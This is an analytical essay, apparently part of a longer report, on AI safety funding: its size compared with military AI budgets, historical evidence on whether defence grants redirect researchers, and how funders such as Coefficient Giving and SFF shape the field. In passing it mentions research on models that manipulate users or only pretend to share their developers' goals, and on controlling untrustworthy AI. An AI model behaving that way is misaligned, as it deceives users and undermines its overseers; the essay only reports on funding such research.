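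*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, shows a much flatter trend in safety funding. It lists about $242 million of itemised grants for 2022 and 2023 and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, a rise from about $121 million to $134 million a year. It also concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Both results probably reflect which grants were easy to itemise. The analysis leaves out donors' yearly totals to avoid double counting, and Coefficient's commitments in 2025 alone exceeded the $335 million listed for 2024 to mid-2026.

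### From a large ratio to "safety is underfunded"

Lee's open letter makes the argument explicitly. It compares $800 billion for the US military with $0.1 billion for AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1, and concludes that anyone content with those budgets must think AI risk 8,000 times smaller than military risk. The argument needs four premises:

- Both budgets exist to prevent comparable harm, which Lee measures as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.
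- The chance of an AI catastrophe is not thousands of times smaller than the chance of a military one.
- A given percentage increase in either budget would cut its risk by a similar percentage.
- Governments should spend money where it reduces the most risk.

Lee assumes that a powerful country's military risk is equivalent to at most an 8% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. One eight-thousandth of that is 0.001%. Lee cites much higher forecasts of an AI catastrophe, with medians of 2.1% among expert forecasters and 5% to 12% among AI experts. Rejecting those forecasts would require extreme confidence. If someone sees even a 0.05% chance of later accepting the 2% figure, their present estimate must be at least 0.05% of 2%, which is 0.001%.

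The third premise matters most, as a short calculation shows. Let *R* be a risk, *B* the budget for reducing it, and *e* the percentage by which the risk falls when the budget rises by 1%. One more dollar then cuts the risk by about *eR*/*B*. The best split is the one where an extra dollar would reduce both risks by the same amount, so the best ratio of military to safety spending is (*e*₁*R*₁)/(*e*₂*R*₂), with 1 for the military and 2 for AI safety. If *e* is the same for both, risks of 8% and 2.1% imply a ratio of about 4 to 1. If *e* is a hundred times smaller for AI safety, the best ratio is about 380 to 1.

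The actual ratio has changed a lot since Lee wrote. The Pentagon's enacted budget for FY2026 was $1.01 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the world is expected to spend $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion on AI safety in 2026. The ratio is therefore between about 500:1 and 860:1. Lee's conclusion still holds even with the hundredfold handicap, but only narrowly, and doubling the assumed military risk would put the current ratio within the justified range. The argument is much stronger for the US government alone, which spends at most about $88 million on civilian safety research, though a government could reasonably take existing private funding into account.

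Lee's argument uses the whole military budget and would not work with defence AI spending alone. Military AI is one means of preventing defeat in war, alongside ships, soldiers and nuclear weapons. The chance of war does not divide neatly between them, so there is no separate "military AI risk" to compare with AI risk. A 200 to 1 ratio of military AI spending to AI safety spending therefore shows how a government divides its AI money, but it is weak evidence about whether either amount is right.

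### What the money would buy

Defence AI money mostly buys equipment, while safety money mostly pays for people, so equipment prices affect the ratio. If the same capability costs less next year, defence AI spending and the ratio could both fall without any change in priorities. The narrow definition removes most of this problem by leaving out drones, but it still includes software sold in large quantities. Counting researchers on each side would measure effort better, but no one publishes a reliable count for military AI.

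A harder objection from commenters on Lee's letter was that armies know how to turn money into defence, but nobody knows how to turn it into AI safety. Lee replied with a thought experiment in which an enemy develops drone swarms that can destroy all of a country's tanks and ships, and no known defence works. Lee thought the country should keep spending, since it might find a defence it could not yet imagine. One commenter answered that "Concrete plans translate into a budget" and determination does not.

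Small sums can fund specific safety projects. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants that total a little over $1 million. One gave $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI to develop tests that the EU's AI Office can use to check whether models manipulate users. Another gave $63,000 towards a public dashboard that lets officials compare test results from different companies. Founders Pledge argues that regulators have the authority to test advanced models but lack the means to do it well. In June 2026 a presidential order directed the US government to evaluate advanced models' hacking abilities before release, so the testing work is growing.

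Funders also turn away many proposals. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new funding project, received 581 applications for $1 million in funding. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and the money covered 33. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 91 would have cost $2.8 million. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

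These cases show unmet demand in the thousands and millions of dollars, but there is evidence against unmet demand in the hundreds of millions. In September 2026 Coefficient began a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 for a new project to more than $200 million for one ready to expand. A funder that has to look for founders probably has more money than organisations ready to use it. The field could quickly absorb a doubling of the US testing centre's budget, but there probably wouldn't be enough managers and experienced researchers to use a sudden increase of several billion dollars.

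Military programmes also have limited capacity to absorb new money. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that DAWG, the Pentagon's drone group, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the Pentagon then asked for $54.6 billion for FY2027, more than 240 times as much. The Senate Appropriations Committee has also criticised the Pentagon for being slow to use its 2025 reconciliation money. If limited capacity is a reason to hold down safety budgets, the same reasoning should apply to drones.

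#### Diminishing returns and timing

Extra money usually achieves less as a field grows. If research output rises with the square root of the budget, four times the money yields twice the results. Philanthropic safety funding will probably grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4 between 2025 and 2026, so under this assumption the last dollar of 2026 would achieve 54% to 63% as much as the last dollar of 2025. The square root is only an illustration, and new organisations may make later grants more productive. Still, the calculation suggests that the case for more philanthropic money is weaker than it was two years ago, unless the risk has grown by more than the returns have fallen. This argument hardly affects the case for funding the US testing centre, whose budget has not grown.

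A yearly ratio also leaves out timing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models safety knowledge as a stock that keeps lowering danger once built up. In its simulations, AI developers can give up a fixed total of customer services to support safety research. Giving them up early did nearly as well as the best rule tested that also allowed cuts to AI research. If the real world resembles the model, $1 billion spent on safety now could be worth more than $1 billion spent a year later, even though both would give the same ratio.

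#### Does safety money speed up AI?

One of Lee's critics argued that spending on safety tends to accelerate AI development. Lee replied that if a campaign added $1 billion each to safety and general AI development, safety funding would multiply several times over, while development spending of at least $200 billion would rise by half a percent or less. This argument is weaker now that safety funding is higher, since $1 billion would increase it by only 50% to 85%. The added money would still favour safety unless the extra safety research helped developers far more than its funding would suggest, which can happen, as training with human feedback shows.

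### The deterrence case

Supporters of military AI compare its budget with a rival's armed forces, not with safety funding. They argue that a country that falls behind in drones and fast decision software invites attack, and that a war would cost far more than the weapons. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China, and blaming regulation and bureaucracy. Defence Secretary Hegseth called the process of buying new weapons technology "unacceptably slow".

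An urgent gap with China in military AI would justify a large defence budget and therefore a large ratio, but the evidence for one is mixed. Public contracts for 2024 suggest that China's army bought less AI than the Pentagon did, but the most important Chinese programmes are probably secret. The Brennan Center warns that reliance on AI could reduce people to data points on a screen and make soldiers more willing to kill, a risk that no budget figure includes.

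The deterrence case is not a reason to keep safety funding small. Doubling the US testing centre's budget would cost $10 million, less than 0.1% of the FY2026 request for autonomy and AI. Lee also notes that politicians resist pausing AI development because they expect China to race ahead. More safety research does not require a pause, so that fear gives little reason to refuse the funding. If both budgets grew very large, military and safety work could still compete for scarce chips and engineers.

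### Other yardsticks

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors called in the journal *Science* for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, or at least $1 for every $2 spent on other AI research. The proposed share is a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation, but it has the advantage of comparing research with research.

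American public funders spend well under a third of their AI budgets on safety. The National Science Foundation's AI request and NIST's AI money total about $710 million, a third of which would be $237 million. The most generous estimate of safety funding, $88 million, is 12% of the total, and CAISI's $10 million is 1.4%. A third of the Pentagon's $1.8 billion AI request for FY2025 would be $600 million. AI Forge would provide at most 0.8% of the full request. Counting half of DARPA's older AI Next campaign as reliability research, which is a generous guess, would raise the share to 12%. AI companies publish too little to be judged by this standard.

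Economists have tried to estimate the ideal budget for AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a common shorthand for the chance of an AI catastrophe, models a planner who weighs the benefits of advanced AI against the risk of human extinction. Even with the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction. That would be trillions of dollars worldwide, and the paper concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But the 10% is what the planner would pay to eliminate the risk. Research might reduce the risk only slightly or not at all, in which case the planner would pay far less.

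The same analysis cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Safety's share of spending is lower, at 0.2% to 1% in 2026, using Lee's range of $200 billion to $600 billion for AI development. The difference is unsurprising, because developers spend heavily on chips and data centres, which produce few papers. Publication counts also depend on which papers are classed as safety research, and they give a short workshop paper the same weight as a major result.

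Nuclear power and medicine have no agreed safety share of spending to compare with AI's. A reactor's containment building is both a safety cost and a construction cost, and it is also a condition of the operating licence. Human trials, usually the most expensive part of developing a drug, test both whether it works and whether it is safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs roughly $1 billion a year, about a hundred times CAISI's FY2026 budget, and recovers most of it through fees from the companies it oversees.

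In both industries, the law makes companies prove that a product is acceptably safe before they can sell or operate it, so most of the money for safety comes from the companies and their customers. The US testing centre and UK AISI test AI models only with the developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Office was due to become the first regulator with binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026, according to Founders Pledge. If such rules spread, companies could pay for much more safety work while government grants stayed the same, and a ratio based on public budgets would not show the change.

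## Does defence money change what researchers study?

Good historical evidence shows that defence money changes which subjects grow. It is much less clear whether the money leads individual researchers to study subjects they would otherwise have left alone. Grants change what established scientists study only slightly, and many return to their earlier work when the money ends. The best measurements come from studies of medical research, British and Swedish academics, and private firms. None of these studies follows AI researchers who took Pentagon grants.

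A link between defence funding and what researchers study could arise in two ways. An agency may steer researchers towards a topic they would not have chosen without its money, or it may select them by finding and funding people who already wanted to do the work.

### Physics and oceanography in the Cold War

After the Second World War the armed forces paid for nearly all academic physics in the United States. Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, a set of MIT lecture slides, uses the historian Paul Forman's figures to put the military share of research funds at 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954. These figures probably count the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that made nuclear weapons, as military. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, names the commission and the Department of Defense as the main channels for government research money, about $1 billion a year by the late 1940s.

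Paul Forman argued in 1987 that defence money had redirected American physics. He used the example of quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. In his account, physicists believed they were following their curiosity, but military needs shaped which problems they chose. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that the money had enlarged physics without distorting it.

Both historians could be right about the same discipline. Suppose it has ten research groups, eight working on fundamental questions and two on devices. Defence money then expands it to a hundred groups, forty on fundamental questions and sixty on devices. The share of groups doing fundamental work falls from 80% to 40%, as Forman would expect, but their number rises from eight to forty, as Kevles would expect.

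Military support for university physics rose by a factor of 20 to 25 between 1938 and 1953, after inflation, according to a history from the optics society Optica. Columbia University's radiation laboratory, for example, began in 1942 with work on radar tubes. After the war the Army Signal Corps gave it $250,000 a year, enough for a staff of 20 and nearly as many graduate students. Charles Townes was running the laboratory when he conceived the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. The Army got the microwave research it wanted, and the work also produced a fundamental advance in physics that might have come later or in another form without the radar work.

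The best evidence against the claim that military funding distorted research comes from individual careers. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that supporters of the claim cite most. These physicists worked on military devices and fundamental problems at the same time, so device work did not simply replace fundamental work. It may still have influenced which fundamental problems looked interesting. Historians can't settle that by comparison, because a discipline that gets 98% of its money from the military has almost no researchers outside the military funding system to compare with.

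Oceanography is an easier case because historians can name the subjects that lost out. The US Navy was the main funder of American marine research during the Cold War, and Oreskes's *Science on a Mission* (2020) traces how its money shaped the field. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives the example of the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich, who proposed in 1965 to look for giant squid with Alvin, a submersible the Navy had paid for. The Navy cared little about sea life. It needed to know the shape of the sea floor and how the water around its submarines behaved, and research on plate tectonics and deep ocean circulation advanced greatly.

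Oreskes also makes a more disputed claim. A reviewer in the journal Oceanography reads her as saying that a funder's motives probably taint the results, so readers should perhaps not trust them. The evidence that some subjects were neglected doesn't depend on this claim. The Navy's priorities can explain why biologists waited decades to see a giant squid even if the sea-floor maps drawn for submarine crews are accurate.

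### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

The history of AI offers one way to test whether defence money changes what researchers study. In 1983 DARPA, then the largest single funder of American computer science, announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to advance machine intelligence. It cost about $1 billion, or $100 million a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. That is roughly $280 million a year at 2026 prices, less than the $400 million a year of DARPA's later AI Next campaign.

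The money paid for computer architectures and for chips made of gallium arsenide, an alternative to silicon. It also paid for one kind of application for each main service. The Air Force was to get a "pilot's associate", the Navy software for managing battles, and the Army robotic vehicles.

Robert Kahn, the DARPA official behind the Strategic Computing programme, conceived it as "a source of patronage for his professional family", in the words of Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). He thought it rather futile to name end products in advance, because nobody could predict what the research would deliver. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was more willing to name them. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says this is a large part of why Cooper, rather than Kahn, succeeded in selling the programme to Washington.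 Researchers therefore got money they already wanted, but on terms Kahn would not have chosen.

The terms of the funding mattered more when priorities changed. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician, took over DARPA's computing office and cut its AI work heavily because he doubted that AI was the next technology to take off. By the early 1990s the agency had shifted its emphasis to large parallel computers. University AI groups had few other funders of that size. The market for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, was collapsing in the same years, so DARPA's decision explains only part of the slump in academic AI that followed. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes the programme's results as mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature. If so, the field might have shrunk even without the cuts.

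DARPA has also influenced AI research by changing how it judges the work. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites research on how this happened in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The Pentagon moved from patient, long-term support to benchmarks, which are shared tests on which groups compete for the best score, and this changed the field's direction and culture.

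### What it takes to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates roughly how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research. It uses data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes requests applications on topics it chooses. Myers measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work and how much money was on offer, then estimated how both affected scientists' decisions to apply. His model accounts for how each applicant's chances depend on who else applies.

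Money mattered far less than a scientist's similarity to a funding call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), citing an early version of the study, reports that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The published abstract calls the sum substantial but gives no dollar figure, so the $1 million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

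At that price, the up to $15 million a year that DARPA's AI Forge might award would pay for about fifteen researchers to change topic slightly. The figure may not apply well to AI. Computer scientists need no new animals or laboratory equipment to change topic, which should make switching cheaper, but they also have better-paid alternatives in industry than most biologists, which could make it more expensive. An agency that wants results on a particular problem will usually find it cheaper to look for people already working on something close to it. Myers found that targeted grants may pay for themselves because they attract more productive scientists, which is a reason to use them to select researchers rather than redirect them.

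Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched people whose grants had aims proposed by the funder with similar people who had proposed their own aims, and used citation patterns to sort their publications into topics before, during and after each grant. Researchers on the funder's topics changed their interests more than the others did, but both groups tended to go back towards their original interests when the grants ended.

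This evidence suggests that a single grant influences what researchers study for about as long as the grant lasts. Cold War physics is consistent with this, because military funding continued for decades and could support a physicist's whole career.

Applying for a grant may also change a researcher's direction, even if the application fails. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, examined calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research for work on topics the foundation had picked. They compared grant winners, unsuccessful applicants and matched scientists who never applied, all in the same fields. The applicants' publications moved towards the topic of the call more than the non-applicants' did, but winners and unsuccessful applicants moved at a similar rate. Differences in how much they published afterwards do not explain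 this similarity.

This result can be read in two ways. Applying may itself change what researchers work on, because writing a proposal takes months of reading and meeting collaborators, and a rejected team may carry on with the idea using other money. In that case a call redirects many more people than it funds, and counting awards understates the funder's influence. Alternatively, the applicants may have applied because they were already heading that way, in which case the call changed hardly anyone's research. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have settled which reading is correct.

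### Private research and open competitions

Defence money might also change what people study by pushing other research out. If engineers are scarce, a government that pays a thousand of them to work on missiles must take them from other work. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), using data on 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015.

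Simply comparing industries would mislead, because governments may choose to back those that are already growing. The three economists therefore predicted each industry's defence research money from the national total and a fixed share for that industry. The national total changes with wars and changes of government, which have little to do with any one industry's prospects. When the total rises, aerospace receives far more of the increase than textiles, so comparing the two industries shows the effect of the money.

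Moretti and colleagues found that public money added to private research. A 10% rise in government-funded research led firms to spend 4.3% more of their own money on research, an estimate raised to between 5% and 6% in a later version of the study. The first estimate implies that about $3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.6 billion of private research. The number of research staff rose too, while wages rose only a little, so firms were doing more research and not just paying more for it. Private research in the same industry also grew in other countries.

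This supports Kevles on volume, but the data cover how much an industry spends on research, not which problems it works on. If an aerospace firm hires a hundred engineers to follow up a missile contract, their work counts as extra private research. Moretti and colleagues also caution that they did not compare defence research with other public research, which might increase private research as much or more. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so defence money could displace more civilian work in AI than in the average industry.

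*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a military funder lets firms choose their own research topics. The US Air Force gives research grants to small firms through competitions. Its conventional competitions set a specific topic, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

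In both kinds of competition, three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force ranked the proposals and set a cutoff for awards. Firms just above the cutoff are nearly the same as firms just below it, so later differences between them can be attributed to the award. The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant before. The table shows how winning an open award changed a firm's chances. The averages are calculated from the effects and percentages that Howell and colleagues report.

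| Outcome | Average for the sample | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the grant scheme | About 17% | +11.4 points |
| Later venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 points |
| A patent | About 11% | +8.9 points |
| A highly original patent | About 4% | +7 points |

Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They did raise a firm's chance of winning another grant from the same scheme, which the economists regard as a sign of lock-in. Two of the economists had ties to the Air Force, one as an employee and one as an unpaid adviser for the study, but the finding that prescribed topics achieved little is unflattering to the Air Force.

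The open competitions seem to have worked largely by selecting firms whose existing work suited the military. Firms adapted products they were already building for private customers, and an award helped them show investors that the military might buy them. Anduril, which makes military drones and software, had set out to sell to the military from the start, so it didn't need to be steered towards defence work. It won its first US government contract through an open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

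The selection of firms is only part of the explanation, though, because much the same firms did better when they had more freedom. Open awards also helped firms that had earlier applied to the conventional competitions, and conventional awards produced more patents when the topic was less specific. University researchers may respond differently, since they rarely have a product to adapt.

### What the Pentagon asks academics to study

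Widder and colleagues come closest to studying AI research itself. They started with 46,175 calls for research proposals that US federal agencies published between late 2007 and late 2023. Of these, 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and the researchers kept the 7,187 that were PDF files. To help choose which calls to read closely, they built a searchable database, grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters to find programmes that recur each year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 themes. They then read three long-running series of calls for basic research and 101 DARPA calls from March 2010 to June 2023 that they found by searching for "AI".

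Their first finding concerns basic research, which the Pentagon defines as the pursuit of knowledge without specific applications in mind. Many academics accept military money for basic research but would refuse to work on weapons. In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which is meant for ambitious "blue sky" projects, the Pentagon repeats this definition but requires the work to be "related to long-term national security needs." An Army call for proposals from historically Black colleges asked for research on laser sensing and mentioned targeting field artillery as a possible use. Researchers who want this funding have a reason to consider military uses when choosing a problem.

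The second finding is a pattern that Widder and colleagues call "one small problem". Officials praise a method, point out that it fails in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix the failure. In a 2021 funding call, officials praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Each shortcoming becomes a reason for the next grant and directs it towards military conditions.

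The calls also show how AI spread into other subjects. In the late 2000s one of the series relied heavily on control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines stable, but around 2012 big data and the study of networks replaced it. In 2017 and 2018 officials still wrote of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and several calls barred applicants from using it. After about 2020 officials treated its success as inevitable while listing many of the same faults. The neuroscience part of the fellowship also moved towards AI. The 2016 version called for ways to help soldiers cope with sleep loss and recover from brain injuries. Later versions focused mostly on brain research that would inspire new AI, and on brain implants and similar devices that would connect soldiers to AI systems.

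The military purpose is explicit in the DARPA calls. In 2010 DARPA sought a smart camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a person leaving a building, and report anything unusual. In a 2019 call it asked for technology to give US forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance." Another 2019 call, on chips that let machine-learning systems learn from new data in real time, was a joint effort with the civilian National Science Foundation, so knowing who funded research does not always show whether it is military or civilian.

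Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative, not as a survey of all the calls for proposals. They read what the Pentagon asked for, not what it funded or what the grant winners published. A university team can add a paragraph about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the research it had already planned, and the calls can't show how often that happens.

The study also doesn't compare defence calls with civilian ones. Interest in AI rose almost everywhere after 2020, so calls from health or energy agencies may have changed in the same way. The 46,175 calls originally downloaded cover all federal agencies, so researchers could check this.

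Some of the evidence suggests that the Pentagon was following researchers rather than setting their agenda, because particular techniques appeared in its funding calls shortly after academics had taken them up. Widder and colleagues call the relationship "mutual enlistment", in which researchers supply the methods and the Pentagon supplies the problems. The calls support that description well, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular researcher would have done something else without the money.

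### Telling steering from selection

Suppose that 40% of papers by Pentagon-funded AI researchers have a clear military use, compared with 10% of papers by researchers without such grants. If the funded researchers were already at 35% before their first grant, 25 points of the 30-point gap reflect who gets funded, and at most 5 reflect the grants changing what researchers study. Attributing the whole gap to the grants would overstate their effect at least sixfold. The same reasoning applies to philanthropic funding for AI safety.

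Selection can still change what a field studies, even if no researcher's interests change. For example, a field might have 100 researchers, 20 of them on military topics. If those 20 have the money to train two students each, the others can train only one each, and students keep their teachers' topics, the military share rises from a fifth to a third in the next generation (40 of 120). Forman's claim about the discipline could therefore be right even if all the physicists he wrote about were studying what they most wanted to.

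A convincing test needs at least the three groups that Mancuso and Broström used, because comparing only winners with losers would miss any effect of applying. It also needs publications from well before the call, to show who was already moving towards the topic, and from several years after the grant ended, to show who went back. The Pentagon could make this possible by giving researchers its lists of rejected applicants. Howell and colleagues' cut-off design would be harder to use for DARPA, whose programme managers have wide discretion and may not rank proposals strictly by score. The conference paper *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges* sets out a larger comparison of papers before and after awards. It covers about 90,000 grants from 100 targeted and 70 untargeted programmes run by Swiss, Norwegian and Danish funders, none of them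 military.

Researchers can also use sudden budget changes to test whether funding affects what academics study. When Schwartz cut DARPA's AI money in 1987, some university departments depended on it far more than others. If the dependent departments left AI faster than similar departments with other funders, and in proportion to their dependence, the money had been keeping them in the field. Researchers could run the same test in reverse on any university programme that grows quickly under the FY2027 budget.

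AI Forge may provide the most direct test, because DARPA shortened its list of research problems after the first round. If the number of papers on the dropped problems falls while the number on the remaining problems keeps growing, including papers by teams that never won an award, that would be good evidence that DARPA's choices influenced what researchers study. The comparison would be unfair if DARPA dropped the problems because researchers had already lost interest in them.

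## Do the funders of AI safety steer what the field works on?

Funders shape AI safety mainly by deciding which projects start and which organisations grow. It is unclear whether their grants also change what individual researchers study, because no published study seems to compare winners of AI safety grants with rejected applicants. The best evidence of influence comes from the funders' own rules, especially their lists of preferred topics and their choice of judges. Governments can go further and change an institute's remit.

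### Money and scientific attention

The broadest data come from the 2026 LessWrong analysis whose grant totals were much flatter than the donors' own. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as grants, papers and new organisations, sorted into 18 research directions. It uses keyword searches of preprints as a rough measure of the scientific attention each direction received.

To compare funding with research attention, the author predicted each direction's number of papers by multiplying its grants by the field's average number of papers per grant dollar. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as predicted, while governance had fewer than predicted. The author concluded that funding and research almost never coincide.

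The factor of 37 probably reflects uncounted money more than neglect by funders. The analysis includes only $1.04 million of grants for interpretability, and about $38 million would have put interpretability at the field's average. A single $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, would have been enough, but the analysis keeps venture capital separate from grants. It also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams. The $96.7 million total for evaluations is presumably too high, because nearly 60% of it consists of multi-year budgets for the Canadian and Australian institutes, which also pay for other work.

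The timing of grants and papers is better evidence of steering than the ratios. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Redwood Research about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, before papers on controlling untrustworthy AI became common. This timing is consistent with steering, although the funder may have backed a group that already had the idea. By contrast, papers on training models with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because companies had adopted the method for their products. The analysis includes no itemised safety grants for that work. Grants probably matter most for work that no company has a commercial reason to fund.

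### Did governments overtake philanthropists?

The same author claims that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". But over the whole period, the itemised grants total about $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments.

The claim about 2023 depends on whether the £100 million that Britain gave the taskforce that became UK AISI is counted in one year or spread over several. Counted in one year, it comes to $125 million, more than the $88 million that the analysis records that year for the two largest donors, Open Philanthropy and SFF. But the analysis puts the institute's budget at about £50 million a year. At that rate, the British money comes to about $63 million a year, less than the donors' total.

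Private donors still have more influence than governments over which safety projects exist, because they provide more of the money. In 2025 even the low estimate of philanthropists' giving was well above the high estimate for the US and British governments, even though the high estimate includes British money that probably starts only in 2027. In 2026 philanthropists will probably provide at least four times as much as the two governments. The analysis misses this growth because its yearly totals for donors stop in 2024.

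### A call with 21 topics

Coefficient's 2025 call for technical safety research offered about $40 million over five months, about a ninth of the $351 million Coefficient committed to AI safety that year. The staff listed 21 research areas and said they would prioritise applications within them. They starred their eight favourites, including tests of whether a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. They marked three others with a dagger to show a high bar, and encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those three.

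Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of importance. This is a sensible way to choose, since evaluators can better judge familiar proposals, but it lets the staff's backgrounds influence the field's priorities. One of the daggered areas was entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. Coefficient said in the same call that it was far from confident that any existing technique would work for such systems. The high bar may have reflected the difficulty of judging such proposals, but it also made funding harder to get for work Coefficient considered necessary.

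Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff could also ask them to connect their project to one of two scenarios in which AI systems at or beyond human level pursue goals nobody intended. The short form took little time, so rejected applicants probably changed direction less than people who spend months on a full proposal. But the funder wanted to attract newcomers and invited people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply.

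### How one donor delegates to twelve judges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives its donors more judges and a less fixed agenda. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round in which twelve recommenders evaluated applications for the donor Jaan Tallinn. For each application, a recommender entered a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn entered similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wanted to defer to each. Software combined the curves into proposed grants, and Tallinn could then adjust the amounts.

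If Tallinn values the first $2 million directed by one recommender above anything directed by another, the first recommender's favourites get money before the second's, even if both recommenders are equally enthusiastic. He can therefore influence the outcome without reading any applications.

SFF also has panels for freedom (work against concentrations of power) and fairness (work that helps disadvantaged people). Any panel can fund any eligible application. The table shows how far the results differed from the plans, in millions of dollars.

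| Panel | 2025 plan | 2025 result | 2026 plan | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6–12 | 15.0 | 10–20 | 13.5 |
| Freedom | 2–4 | 14.0 | 2–4 | 31.2 |
| Fairness | 2–4 | 1.8 | 2–4 | 8.0 |
| Average of all recommenders | None | 3.6 | None | 10.4 |

The freedom panel's three recommenders directed nearly as much money in 2025 as the main panel's six. The freedom panel recommended $1.56 million of the $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, while the main panel recommended $46,000. The gap may overstate their disagreement, because a recommender has less reason to fund a group that others are already funding. Still, the choice of recommenders mattered more than the planned budgets.

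Tallinn's influence begins before the recommenders see an application. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an applicant must first win a small, fast "Speculation Grant" to be guaranteed a place in the round. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the people who approve these grants, and those people weigh his priorities, which include certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches for AI. Manifund reports that about 40 people each have $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants.

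In 2026 SFF also consulted a panel of nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 disputed grants. SFF has named four of the nine, and three of those four received grant recommendations in the 2025 round. The panel could not approve or veto grants, but it let past grantees comment on which other groups should get money.

### Grants by invitation

Funders that accept general applications expect to give only about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the $1.85 billion total in Manifund's list. Coefficient, with 54%, runs calls on particular subjects but finds most grants through its own research. The remaining 38% belongs to funders that had neither general applications nor an open call at the start of November. These shares are approximate because they rely on the funders' own targets.

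Invited grants can be approved very quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the institute he founded, which will draw mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. This saves time in a fast-changing field, but it leaves fewer people who might object to a colleague's favourite idea.

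Organizations that regrant a funder's money can add their own restrictions. FAR.AI used a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to fund other researchers, but according to its *Grantmaking* page, it could only consider people nominated by experts with a strong record because its staff time was limited. A researcher outside those experts' networks may therefore have no way to propose a project.

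#### Several names, one main source

A group with many backers can still depend on one donor. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes the group's supporters as diverse. A copy of a Coefficient grant record in Longterm Wiki (2026) shows $28.7 million for FAR.AI over three years, approved in September 2025. If the $30 million includes that grant, Coefficient supplied up to about 95% of it. FAR.AI could continue without Schmidt Sciences or SFF, but losing Coefficient would probably force it to shrink.

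SFF has tried to reduce this kind of dependence with matching pledges, which pay out only if a grantee raises money elsewhere. These pledges made up about 28% of the 2025 round. Applicants who accepted them got a boost in the evaluation, so the scheme also favoured groups that could attract other donors.

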